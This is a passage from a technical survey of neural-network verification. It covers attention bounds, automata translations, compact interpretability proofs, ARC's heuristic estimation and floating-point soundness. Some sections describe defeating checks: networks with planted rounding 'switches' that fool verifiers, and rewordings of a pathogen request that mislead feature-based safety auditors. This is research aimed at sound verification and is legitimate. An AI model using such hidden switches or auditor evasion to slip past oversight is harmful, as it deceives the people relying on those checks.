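In 2021, Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, whatever its depth, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. An earlier theorem by Baader and others shows that every continuous function can be closely approximated by some ReLU network whose interval bounds are almost exact. The two theorems are compatible because the earlier one allows a small error and lets us choose the network to suit the function. That network may be enormous, and nothing in ordinary training would steer towards it.

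Linear bounds can also be too loose when they relax one neuron at a time. The function max(x, y) can be written as y + ρ(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1. Any convex set that contains this piece of the ReLU's graph also contains the line between its endpoints, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). At x = y = 1, a relaxation must therefore allow ρ(0) to be as large as ½, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 for a function that never exceeds 1. The bound for the example from Athavale and colleagues in the previous section stayed at 2.5 instead of 2 for the same reason, because its function is x₁ + max(x₁, x₂).

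Writing max(x, y) as a different ReLU network doesn't avoid the problem. In 2024 Baader and colleagues proved that relaxing neurons one at a time cannot give exact bounds on every box for any ReLU network that computes this function. Hadi Salman and colleagues measured the practical effect in 2019. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds of this kind and found them only slightly better than those of much faster methods.

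Splitting into cases overcomes this barrier. If x ≥ y the formula is x, if x ≤ y it is y, and neither exceeds 1. Cutting planes, which relate several neurons, can also help. But tighter descriptions are harder to compute with. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) considers minimising a weighted sum of some numbers and their ReLUs. Over a box, we can treat each number separately. Over a zonotope, which records how the numbers depend on one another, the same problem is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network and so is NP-hard.

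### Products and softmax

Attention is harder to bound than a layer of ReLUs. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attribute the difficulty to the fact that attention multiplies and divides pairs of quantities that both vary with the input. In a feed-forward network, every multiplication is by a fixed weight.

Suppose two numbers q and k each lie within r of a known value. Any linear bound on the product qk is off by at least r² when both numbers are at the centre of their ranges. For a ReLU whose input lies between −r and r, the best linear relaxation is off by at most r/2. Doubling r therefore doubles the ReLU error but quadruples the product error. Products are easy to bound tightly when the ranges are tiny, but become much harder as the ranges grow from layer to layer. A single attention score in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is the sum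 of 64 such products.

Splitting also helps less with a product than with a ReLU. One split at 0 makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side, but splitting the ranges of q and k only shrinks the error in bounding their product and never removes it. Halving both ranges creates four cases and reduces the error to a quarter. Branch and bound may therefore never terminate on a property that holds with zero margin.

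Softmax adds exponentials, which magnify uncertainty. If we know only that a score lies between −5 and 5, its exponential could be anything from 0.007 to 148. Bounding each softmax weight separately also ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the second weight could be larger than the first. But because the weights add up to 1, the second can be at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.35, so the first is always larger.

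*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this constraint into its bounds. It also represents the products of queries and keys exactly, using an extension of zonotopes that allows generators to be multiplied. Multiplying two such sets with 128 generators each creates 16,384 new generators, so the method has to merge most of them into a cruder error term before continuing.

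### Texts of any length

Language models also take inputs of different lengths. Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange studied transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They proved that, for the idealised versions theorists usually consider, with no limit on the length of the text, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the network accepts any text at all. Proofs of this kind typically involve building a network that accepts a text only if it is a complete and correct record of a given program running until it stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a text exists could also decide whether the program ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

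If the network's numbers have a fixed number of digits, the problem becomes decidable, but Sälzer and colleagues found versions of it that are NEXPTIME-hard. In the worst case, these take exponential time even on a machine that can guess the right answer and only has to check it. Unlike the hardness of 3-SAT, this lower bound doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

A real language model reads a limited number of tokens, so in principle we could test it on every possible text. But the number of texts of up to n tokens grows like |V|ⁿ, where |V| is the vocabulary size (Agarwal, Faizi et al., 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*). GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens and 10⁴⁸¹⁴ texts that fill its 1,024-token limit.

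A checker that can only run the model and look at its outputs has to try every possible input text in the worst case, because the model might misbehave on a single text that the checker skipped. Sampling can support a weaker claim: if three million random texts produce no failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million for texts drawn in the same way. This is little help against someone who is searching for a text that makes the model fail. Methods that read the weights, such as bound propagation, aren't subject to the requirement to try every text.

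### Replacing a transformer with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose to translate the transformer into a simpler machine that is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a matrix M for each token, and it gives a text w₁w₂…wₙ the value

ν M_{w₁} M_{w₂} ⋯ M_{wₙ} τ,

where ν is a fixed row of numbers and τ a fixed column. The size of the matrices is the number of states. Efficient algorithms can decide, for example, whether two weighted automata give every text the same value.

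The first of the translation's two steps rewrites a single attention layer as a loop that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, much like online softmax. The published construction divides by the sum of the exponentials twice, but omitting the final division fixes this. The loop also needs the last token's query before it starts, so it can't read text from left to right as it arrives.

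The second step finds the automaton. Let f(w) be the loop's output for the text w. We make a table with a row for every possible beginning p and a column for every possible ending s, and enter f(ps), the value of the joined text. By a theorem Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published in 1961, an automaton with r states can compute f exactly if the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a combination of the same r rows. For example, if f counts how often the letter a occurs in a text, then f(ps) = f(p) + f(s), so every row is the row for the empty text plus a constant, and two states are enough. When the rank is too large, the method keeps only the most important part of the table, and the automaton approximates f.

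The table is far too big for real vocabularies. With GPT-2's vocabulary, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. That makes about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, each of which requires running the network. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer, and their construction covers only one attention layer. They argue that any approach of this kind will face the same exponential growth in computation, but they derive it only for their own algorithm.

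### What people have verified about language models

Zhang and colleagues tried to verify the output of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They believe nobody had previously done this for a model this large. The model represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and they try to prove that the most likely next token stays the same even if every number changes by up to 0.002. They report success for 45 of 50 inputs when they compare only the 20 leading candidates for the next token, and for 20 of 50 when they include the whole vocabulary.

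The result covers only a very small set of inputs. The paper estimates that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. The box around a text therefore contains no other text, so the result doesn't cover typos or synonyms.

These results are also not proofs in the sense used so far. The method approximates the network by a linear function, estimates the error from samples, and doubles the estimate to be safe. When the estimate was multiplied by 1.5 instead, an attack changed the answer for two inputs that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for an error bound that needs no sampling. On a small test model, however, this bound was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate, so the method could probably certify few of the same inputs with it.

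The largest model they tested was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, and only for a property of the attention in one layer. Each input took about 2,700 seconds, compared with 22 for a similar test on the smaller model. DeepSeek-V3 has about 5,400 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, and developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their sizes. Lu and colleagues could verify DeepSeek-V3's training plan because comparing two programs doesn't require bounds on what the trained network computes.

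Proving a claim about one input at a time takes much less computation, because the verifier can just run the network on that input. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) examines a version of GPT-2 that turns the description of a part into a sequence of operations. The model was right on every test case when it always chose the most likely next operation, but it will sometimes pick an unlikely one if it samples from its probabilities instead. Like the tool of Gross and colleagues, the method explores the likely sequences for one input at a time. It then calculates an interval that must contain the probability of a given outcome.

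### Dividing a network into parts

Another way to reduce the computation is to verify a large network in pieces. If the first part sends every input in a set A into a set B, and the second part sends everything in B into a set C, then the whole network sends A into C. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof about the second part assumes what the first part guarantees. The argument about thirty tents has this form. Every set in it is the range from 0 to 1, so one proof about T covers all thirty copies.

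B is hard to choose. A box loses the relations between the numbers passed from one part to the next, just as interval bounds do inside T, but a more detailed set makes the proof about each part harder.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) propose verifying GPT-2 this way, one block at a time. So far they have bounded how far simpler replacements for individual layers can deviate from the originals. For each layer, they ran the model on variants of a sentence and built the input set around the resulting points. This set isn't guaranteed to contain every possible output of the earlier layers, so the separate results don't yet combine into a proof about the whole model. For layer 6, the sets they could handle were about five times too small. A larger set makes the next proof harder and may require larger sets in all the later layers, so Ladner and Althoff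 suggest retraining some blocks to produce tighter bounds.

Designing a network for verification from the start can make size much less of an obstacle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters whose Lipschitz bounds certify their robustness. If a network is 1-Lipschitz and the score of the winning class exceeds every other score by at least m, then changing the image by a distance less than m/√2 cannot alter the answer. The verifier only has to run the network once and compare the scores.

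Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this would work for language models. Attention sometimes has to switch sharply from one word to another, and a Lipschitz bound limits how quickly it can do so. The bound is also stated in terms of distance between lists of numbers, so even with a good one, we wouldn't know which texts it covers.

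## Using knowledge of a network's mechanism to shorten proofs

One short proof covered thirty copies of the tent function because we knew that T maps the range from 0 to 1 into itself. A trained network doesn't come with facts like this, but researchers can sometimes find them by studying its weights. They call this work mechanistic interpretability, and it aims to describe the algorithm a network has learned in terms a person can follow. If the description is right, it should let us prove things about the network with less computation.

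### Accuracy as a theorem

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. Their theorems are about a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs, instead of its robustness around a few of them, and have the form

accuracy of M ≥ b.

A theorem like this needs a mathematical definition of the right answer and a stated distribution of inputs, so the method currently applies to toy tasks that have both.

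The proof combines a program C, which reads a network's weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is written only once. Running C on a particular network gives the lower bound b, and the record of that run completes the proof. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation C performs.

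Two such programs need no understanding of the network. One always returns 0, which is a correct but useless bound. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but takes the most computation. A good explanation should let us write a program that is much faster than brute force and returns a bound close to the true accuracy. A wrong explanation can only lower b. It can't lead to a false theorem, because the argument about C holds for all weights. We can therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof and how tight a bound it gives.

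### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers with only one attention layer, containing one attention head (a single set of query, key and value weights). The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the right answer is the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so it is feasible to test them all and get an exact accuracy for comparison.

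The networks work in a simple way. The answer comes from the last position, which attends to all four numbers. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever the number rises by 1, almost regardless of the last number. Because softmax takes exponentials, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. The network then copies whatever it attends to. On the input 20, 23, 22, 5, the number 23 gets about 76 per cent of the attention and 22 gets about 22 per cent, so the answer is 23. A harder input is 22, 22, 22, 23, where the three copies of 22 together get 47 per cent of the attention and 23 gets 53 per cent.

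The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes an average. Take an input whose largest number is m and whose last number is q, and call the other two a and b. For a wrong answer j, let g(t) be the lead that j would have over m if all the attention went to the number t, and let w(t) be the exponential of t's attention score. If we ignore the small effect of position, the network prefers j to m when

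w(m)g(m) + w(q)g(q) + w(a)g(a) + w(b)g(b) > 0.

Softmax also divides by the sum of the weights, but this doesn't change the sign. The expression is the average of the corresponding expressions for two simpler inputs, one with a in place of b and one with b in place of a. If the network is right on both inputs, both expressions are negative for every j, so their average is too, and the network is right on the original input.

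Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, which reduces the combinations from 16.8 million to at most 64³ = 262,144. The full proof also accounts for position by assuming the least favourable order. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent and takes about four million times less computation than brute force.

Shorter proofs have to avoid going through all these triples. Since small numbers get little attention, one program groups together all the numbers well below m and assumes the worst case for them. This requires bounding sums such as f(x, y) + g(y, z) while going through only two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately can give a very poor bound, because the two minima may occur at different values of y. Suppose f is −y and g is y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1, but the separate minima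 add up to −10.1. The bound improves if we move the average of g over z, which is y, from g to f. Then f becomes −y + y = 0, g becomes z, and the bound is exactly −0.1. In the real proofs, this trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

Another way to shorten the proof is to approximate the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. The last number hardly affects the scores, so the rows are nearly identical. A table whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank 1, and two lists of 64 numbers can describe it. Any table is a sum of rank-1 tables of decreasing size. Here the largest has size 7,800 on average and the next 13, so a program can use the largest and bound the effect of the rest.

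| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Attention table replaced by rank 1 | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

These are averages over the 151 networks. The rank-1 proofs don't save any computation at this size, although the amount they need should grow more slowly as networks get larger. The shorter proofs are far from tight, since the accuracy they guarantee is 70 per cent or less for networks that are almost always right.

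Gross and colleagues tried 102 such programs and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fit the network. Among programs that treat the attention table as rank 1, equally long proofs tended to give tighter bounds for networks whose table was closer to rank 1. They couldn't much shorten the part of the proof showing that the network copies the number it attends to, and they didn't fully understand how the weights do this. They acknowledge that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

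### Structureless errors

The attention table is a product of four matrices of weights. An even shorter proof would avoid multiplying them by approximating each one separately. Each matrix is the sum of a simple part that the explanation covers and a small remainder with no apparent pattern. Multiplying four such sums gives 16 terms, and 15 of them contain at least one remainder. If we don't know how the remainders interact, the error bound has to allow for them reinforcing each other as much as possible. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guaranteed accuracy was useless.

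For example, if we add 1,000 numbers that are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3 in magnitude. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the magnitude is 10, about 30 times as much. If the output of each step is the input to the next, these factors multiply, and after three steps the worst case is about 30,000 times the typical one.

Multiplying the matrices out would show that the true error is small, but the proof was meant to avoid this computation. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, some true statements about a network's accuracy have only long proofs, however well people understand the rest of the network. This is still a conjecture, and what looks like noise may have a structure that nobody has noticed.

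### Using proofs to compare explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to investigate a disagreement between two earlier papers, which had studied the same kind of network but described different algorithms. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two of them, x and y, the network has to name the single rearrangement x⋆y that has the same effect as doing both.

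Wu and colleagues found that the network's score for an answer z depends almost entirely on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. For the right answer, this is x⁻¹⋆x⋆y⋆y⁻¹, which leaves every object where it was. In an idealised network that has this property exactly, the right answer scores higher than the next-best answer by the same margin for all 120² = 14,400 pairs, so the margin only has to be calculated once. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores are from the ideal ones. It counts a pair as correct if the difference is too small to cancel the margin.

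This took a third as long as brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations. These results are good evidence for the new explanation but weaker evidence against the earlier ones, because a person has to turn each explanation into a program and may do it badly. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the other 55 per cent of networks work differently or just have loose bounds.

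Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods. They consider compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many of these criteria. The tightness of the bound measures how accurate an explanation is, and the length of the proof measures how simple it is. But proof length here means running time, and simplicity can also mean having few parts or a short description. An explanation consisting of a long list of special cases could still lead to a fast program.

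People wrote all of these proofs by hand, for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate writing them with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that reconstructs the values in every layer of the first from a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the reconstruction of one layer is off by at most ε and the next layer is K-Lipschitz, the error in the next layer is at most Kε plus any new error introduced there. The error bound can therefore grow from layer to layer, as Lipschitz bounds do.

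For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the resulting bound is useless for the whole model, though not for a single layer of ordinary neurons. Part of the error arises because the proof treats each neuron as responding to only one feature, when several affect it at once. Retraining the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This reduces that part of the error but doesn't stop errors from growing between layers.

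### Certifying what a head attends to

Interpretability researchers often examine a network on one input at a time and report, for instance, that a certain attention head looks mainly at a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues, who also tried to verify GPT-2's output, check whether such a finding still holds when every number that represents the input changes by up to ε. Their method can certify three kinds of claim about one head, one position and one text:

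- The same token, or the same few tokens, always get the most attention.
- A chosen group of tokens always gets at least a stated share of the attention.
- The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, stays within a stated range.

Zhang and colleagues applied the first claim to heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer. Earlier research had identified both as detectors of repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 10 always showed the expected pattern. The certificate covered all 60 sentences at ε = 0.0005 and 95 per cent of them at 0.001, but none at 0.002. For head 1, it covered only one sentence at the smallest ε and none at the larger values. They say this difference is invisible when one looks at single inputs. That seems too strong, because head 1 showed the expected pattern in only 36 of the 60 sentences even when the inputs were unchanged.

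The method certified the most-attended token in 70.2 per cent of cases in GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.001. An attack failed to change it in 72.7 per cent, so 2.5 per cent of cases remain undecided. In the second layer, the figures are 47.9 and 78.1 per cent, which leaves about 30 per cent undecided. The second-layer results, like those for GPT-2's output, depend on an error estimate from samples, so only the first-layer results are full proofs.

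A certificate of this kind doesn't show that the head matters, or that it serves the purpose researchers attribute to it. Zhang and colleagues trained tiny networks with two heads to find a repeated token, then removed one head. In the network they examined most closely, the head with the more stable attention was less useful, because the task requires attention to move when the input changes. When they used this observation to choose which head to remove in 20 such networks, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent when they chose by a standard measure of sensitivity.

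### Do explanations survive rewording?

Ladner and Althoff are more pessimistic, but their argument doesn't include a theorem that interpretability is impossible. It combines measurements with three premises:

1. Interpretations of large language models usually come from a simpler replacement for part of the model, and not from the model itself.
2. They are trustworthy only if the replacement computes nearly the same thing as the part it stands for, even on inputs that someone has chosen to mislead it.
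3. If someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, the same main features should stay active.

The replacements are networks in which only a few features, each with a label such as "pathogen", are active at a time. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which someone asks about culturing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the main features concern workplace culture instead, so a safety auditor who relied on those features would let the request through.

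They measured the effect by comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording. In the worst layer for one of GPT-2's replacements, roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 2 remained after a language model rephrased the sentence. These are the most extreme results among the nine replacements tested, which cover five model families. For one replacement trained on Google's Gemma 2, about 15 features remained after the one-word change and about 10 after the rephrasing.

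It is questionable whether the features should stay the same. A dictionary synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, especially if the word has several senses, as "culture" does. GPT-2 predicts a different next token after 21 per cent of the single-word changes. When the model responds differently, a faithful replacement should show different features. Ladner and Althoff accept this and expect stable features only from a robust model. They also point out that a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

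Their stronger evidence comes from the proved limits on how far GPT-2's replacements can deviate from the original layers. Both these limits and the largest deviations found by search tend to increase in later layers, so loose verifier bounds don't fully explain the problem. This supports the conclusion that current replacements can be unfaithful, whether or not the model is robust.

In the same experiments, retraining one of GPT-2's replacements with a loss based on verification reduced the proved limit by about 90 per cent. Fewer features were also active at a time, which makes them easier to read. But a verifier could still guarantee only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features under rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own lack of robustness, which a better replacement would reproduce. Even a close match could miss something important if the replacement has no feature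 for it.

### Heuristic arguments

A worst-case proof has to allow for structureless errors all reinforcing each other. A heuristic argument instead treats them as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For the 1,000 small errors above, a heuristic argument would predict a total of around 0.3, while a proof can only guarantee a total of at most 10. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed making this kind of reasoning precise. Doing so has become the main research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues.

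Suppose we want to estimate the average of z(1 − z) for z between 0 and 1. Each factor averages ½, so if we treat them as unrelated, we get ½ × ½ = ¼. But one factor falls whenever the other rises, and adding their covariance, −1/12, gives the correct value of 1/6. The first estimate was 50% too high, and nothing in the calculation revealed this. Unlike such an estimate, a proved bound can't turn out to be false when we learn more, although it may be loose.

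ARC wants these estimates to come from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with a function that is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. The task is to estimate its average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and get 1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480, a sum of 40. Sampling would give an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC's method starts by assuming that the values average zero and are unrelated to each other, so we can't use the 1,000 results to predict the rest. Its estimate is 40/2³⁰, almost exactly 0. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero, but not that the values are unrelated.

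Random tests usually miss rare failures, but an estimate based on the weights might still detect them, so the potential advantage is greatest there. ARC conjectures that for any architecture, some method of this kind can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as efficiently as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

The latest results support this for simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for wide feed-forward networks whose weights are still random. The method passes statistics such as means and correlations from layer to layer. In both theory and experiments, it needs substantially less computation than sampling to reach the same precision. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

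Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that makes quantities related. An estimator would need a description of this structure, and ARC's researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this problem. ARC also hopes to train models to reduce their estimated risk of catastrophe. This could fail if training finds weights for which the estimate is low but the risk is high, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even when models are optimised against it.

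There may also be no practical way to find the structure in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, no efficient method could recover it after training. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms.

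## From a verified model to the program that runs

A theorem about a trained network usually describes a function on the real numbers, but the deployed program rounds the result of almost every operation. The verifier may also contain bugs, and converting the network to another file format may change what the network computes. Any of these problems can leave people with a proof, or an apparent proof, that doesn't apply to the program they run.

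### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 binary digits, which is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above that, only even numbers are available. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it to 2²⁴. On such a machine,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Addition is therefore not associative, and 32-bit numbers don't form a monoid under addition. Switching to 64-bit numbers only moves the problem to 2⁵³.

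Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can matter when a proof leaves little margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed an efficient search for such cases and found inputs that violated robustness claims two verifiers had reported as proved.

A careful verifier allows for its own rounding. When it adds two ranges and an endpoint isn't representable, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the computed range always contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this isn't enough, because the range need not contain the result that the deployed program computes. They use sums like this one, with 512 ones:

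1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴.

When the terms are added from left to right, every intermediate result is representable, so a verifier that follows this order computes a range containing only 512. A program that starts with 2²⁴ loses every 1 it adds and ends with 0. On parallel hardware, the order of addition is chosen for speed and can depend on the software library, the processor and even the number of inputs in a batch.

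Szász and colleagues used such sums as hidden switches in a classifier of handwritten digits. The network behaves normally if the sum has its expected value and gives wrong answers otherwise. On the same graphics processor and with the same software, one of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent one at a time. Another was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

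They then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight detected the switch that depended on batch size, but none detected the one that depended on precision. Four missed a harder switch based on order, which one of the tested combinations of hardware and software set off. All eight missed the hardest switch, based on a sum like the one above, although none of the tested combinations set it off. An attacker has to plant these switches, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often rounding changes an ordinary network's answers. It matters more to someone who relies on a verifier to check a network from a supplier they don't trust.

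### Bounding the rounding error

One remedy is to fix the order of additions, the precision and the rounding rule in the deployed program, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Interval bounds then contain the program's actual output. Szász and colleagues think verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

This seems too pessimistic if only the order is unknown. By a classical result, the computed sum of n numbers differs from the exact sum by at most

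(n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For the sum with 512 ones, the formula allows an error of about 1,026, so a verifier that widened its range by this amount would include the result 0. For 1,000 numbers of size 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.006. The drawback is that this extra width accumulates from layer to layer and makes true properties harder to prove.

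Studying a particular algorithm can give a much smaller bound. *ELSA* (2026) does this for one-pass attention, which summarises blocks of scores and merges the summaries. If the merges form a tree, each score passes through only as many merges as the tree has levels. A merge multiplies earlier results by exponentials that never exceed 1, so it doesn't magnify their relative errors, and it adds a new relative error of at most cu for a small constant c. For n scores in blocks of B, the number of levels is roughly

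log₂ B + 2 log₂(n/B).

With 16,384 scores in blocks of 128, this is 7 + 14 = 21. The stated error bound is about 21u, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about nu, or 10⁻³, for adding the scores one at a time.

The derivation ignores terms of order u², which are negligible here, and drops the constant c in its last line. Each merge involves four rounded operations, so 5 × 10⁻⁶ is a safer figure. The derivation also tracks the error in the sum of the exponentials, which are all positive, and then applies the result to the attention output, where values of opposite sign can nearly cancel. For example, if two equally weighted values are 1 and −0.999999, the output is 0.0000005, and an error of a millionth in one of them is larger than the output. Measuring the error against the size of the values instead of the output would avoid this.

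The scores also contain rounding errors before any merging starts. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LAMPAttention* how these errors affect the softmax weights. To a first approximation, an error in a score with weight p has an effect proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is ½ but about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Their algorithm therefore computes most scores with 8-bit arithmetic and recomputes the sensitive blocks with 16-bit arithmetic. They have tested it only in simulation, because no commercial processor supports the 8-bit operations it needs. The algorithm has no guarantee of accuracy, because the analysis assumes that rounding doesn't change which score is largest, and the algorithm uses an adjustable safety margin instead of a worst-case bound.

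### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 1, and a tool finds an input for which it computes 1.00001. Another program might compute 0.99998 for the same input.

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 settle such cases by running every submitted input in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the computed output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input is not penalised for a wrong answer, but tools that claimed a proof don't lose points either.

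Ladner and colleagues describe this rule as a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a different version or processor might give a different result on a borderline input. Fixing the version makes the result reproducible, but it can still be wrong over the real numbers. In principle, a tool could correctly prove a property over the real numbers and still lose points because the reference program rounded an output the wrong way.

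### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their errors have nothing to do with rounding. Ladner and colleagues list how many answers from each tool in the main track were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

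These numbers also include cases where a tool correctly claimed a violation but its counterexample was missing or faulty, so they aren't a count of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for submission, and has since fixed it. Ladner and colleagues don't explain NeuralSAT's 94.

A low number isn't strong evidence of soundness either. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query, so they notice a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox uses a sampling-based method that its developer describes as unsound. It reported that 204 properties hold, yet it has only two entries in the list.

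The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this by planting counterexamples. It contains 60 queries about two networks, and in some of them the proposers have hidden an input that violates the property but is hard to find with the usual search. To see how an input can hide, we can add a narrow spike of height 1 to the tent function T at z = 0.3:

T(z) + ρ(t + 1) − 2ρ(t) + ρ(t − 1), where t = 1,000,000(z − 0.3).

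The spike is zero except within a millionth of 0.3. At 0.3 the output is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, which violates the claim that it never exceeds 1. A random test has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a violation. A search that follows the slope from outside the spike climbs towards z = ½ or finds no sign of the spike. A verifier that reports the claim as proved must have a bug, and the person who planted the spike can demonstrate that bug.

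The sat_relu benchmark also has known answers, because its proposer built 50 queries from formulas with a solution and 50 from formulas without one. Like all tests, such benchmarks can expose bugs but can't prove that there are none.

### Certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If a verifier instead reports that no counterexample exists, it can support this with a certificate, a record that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro et al., 2025) argues for this approach because it is usually infeasible to prove a whole verifier correct, and with certificates only the checker has to be correct.

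Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to the solver Marabou. A certificate is a tree of cases. At the end of each branch is a list of multipliers which shows that the conditions in that case contradict one another. For the claim T(z) ≤ 1, a counterexample would need

2z − 2q − 1 > 0, where q = ρ(2z − 1).

If the ReLU is off, then q = 0 and 1 − 2z ≥ 0. We multiply the three conditions by 1, 2 and 1 and add them:

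(2z − 2q − 1) + 2q + (1 − 2z) = 0.

The first term would have to be positive, the second is zero and the third is never negative, so the sum would have to be positive. But everything on the left cancels, so no counterexample exists in this case. If the ReLU is on, then q − (2z − 1) = 0 and 2z − 1 ≥ 0, and the same multipliers work:

(2z − 2q − 1) + 2(q − (2z − 1)) + (2z − 1) = 0.

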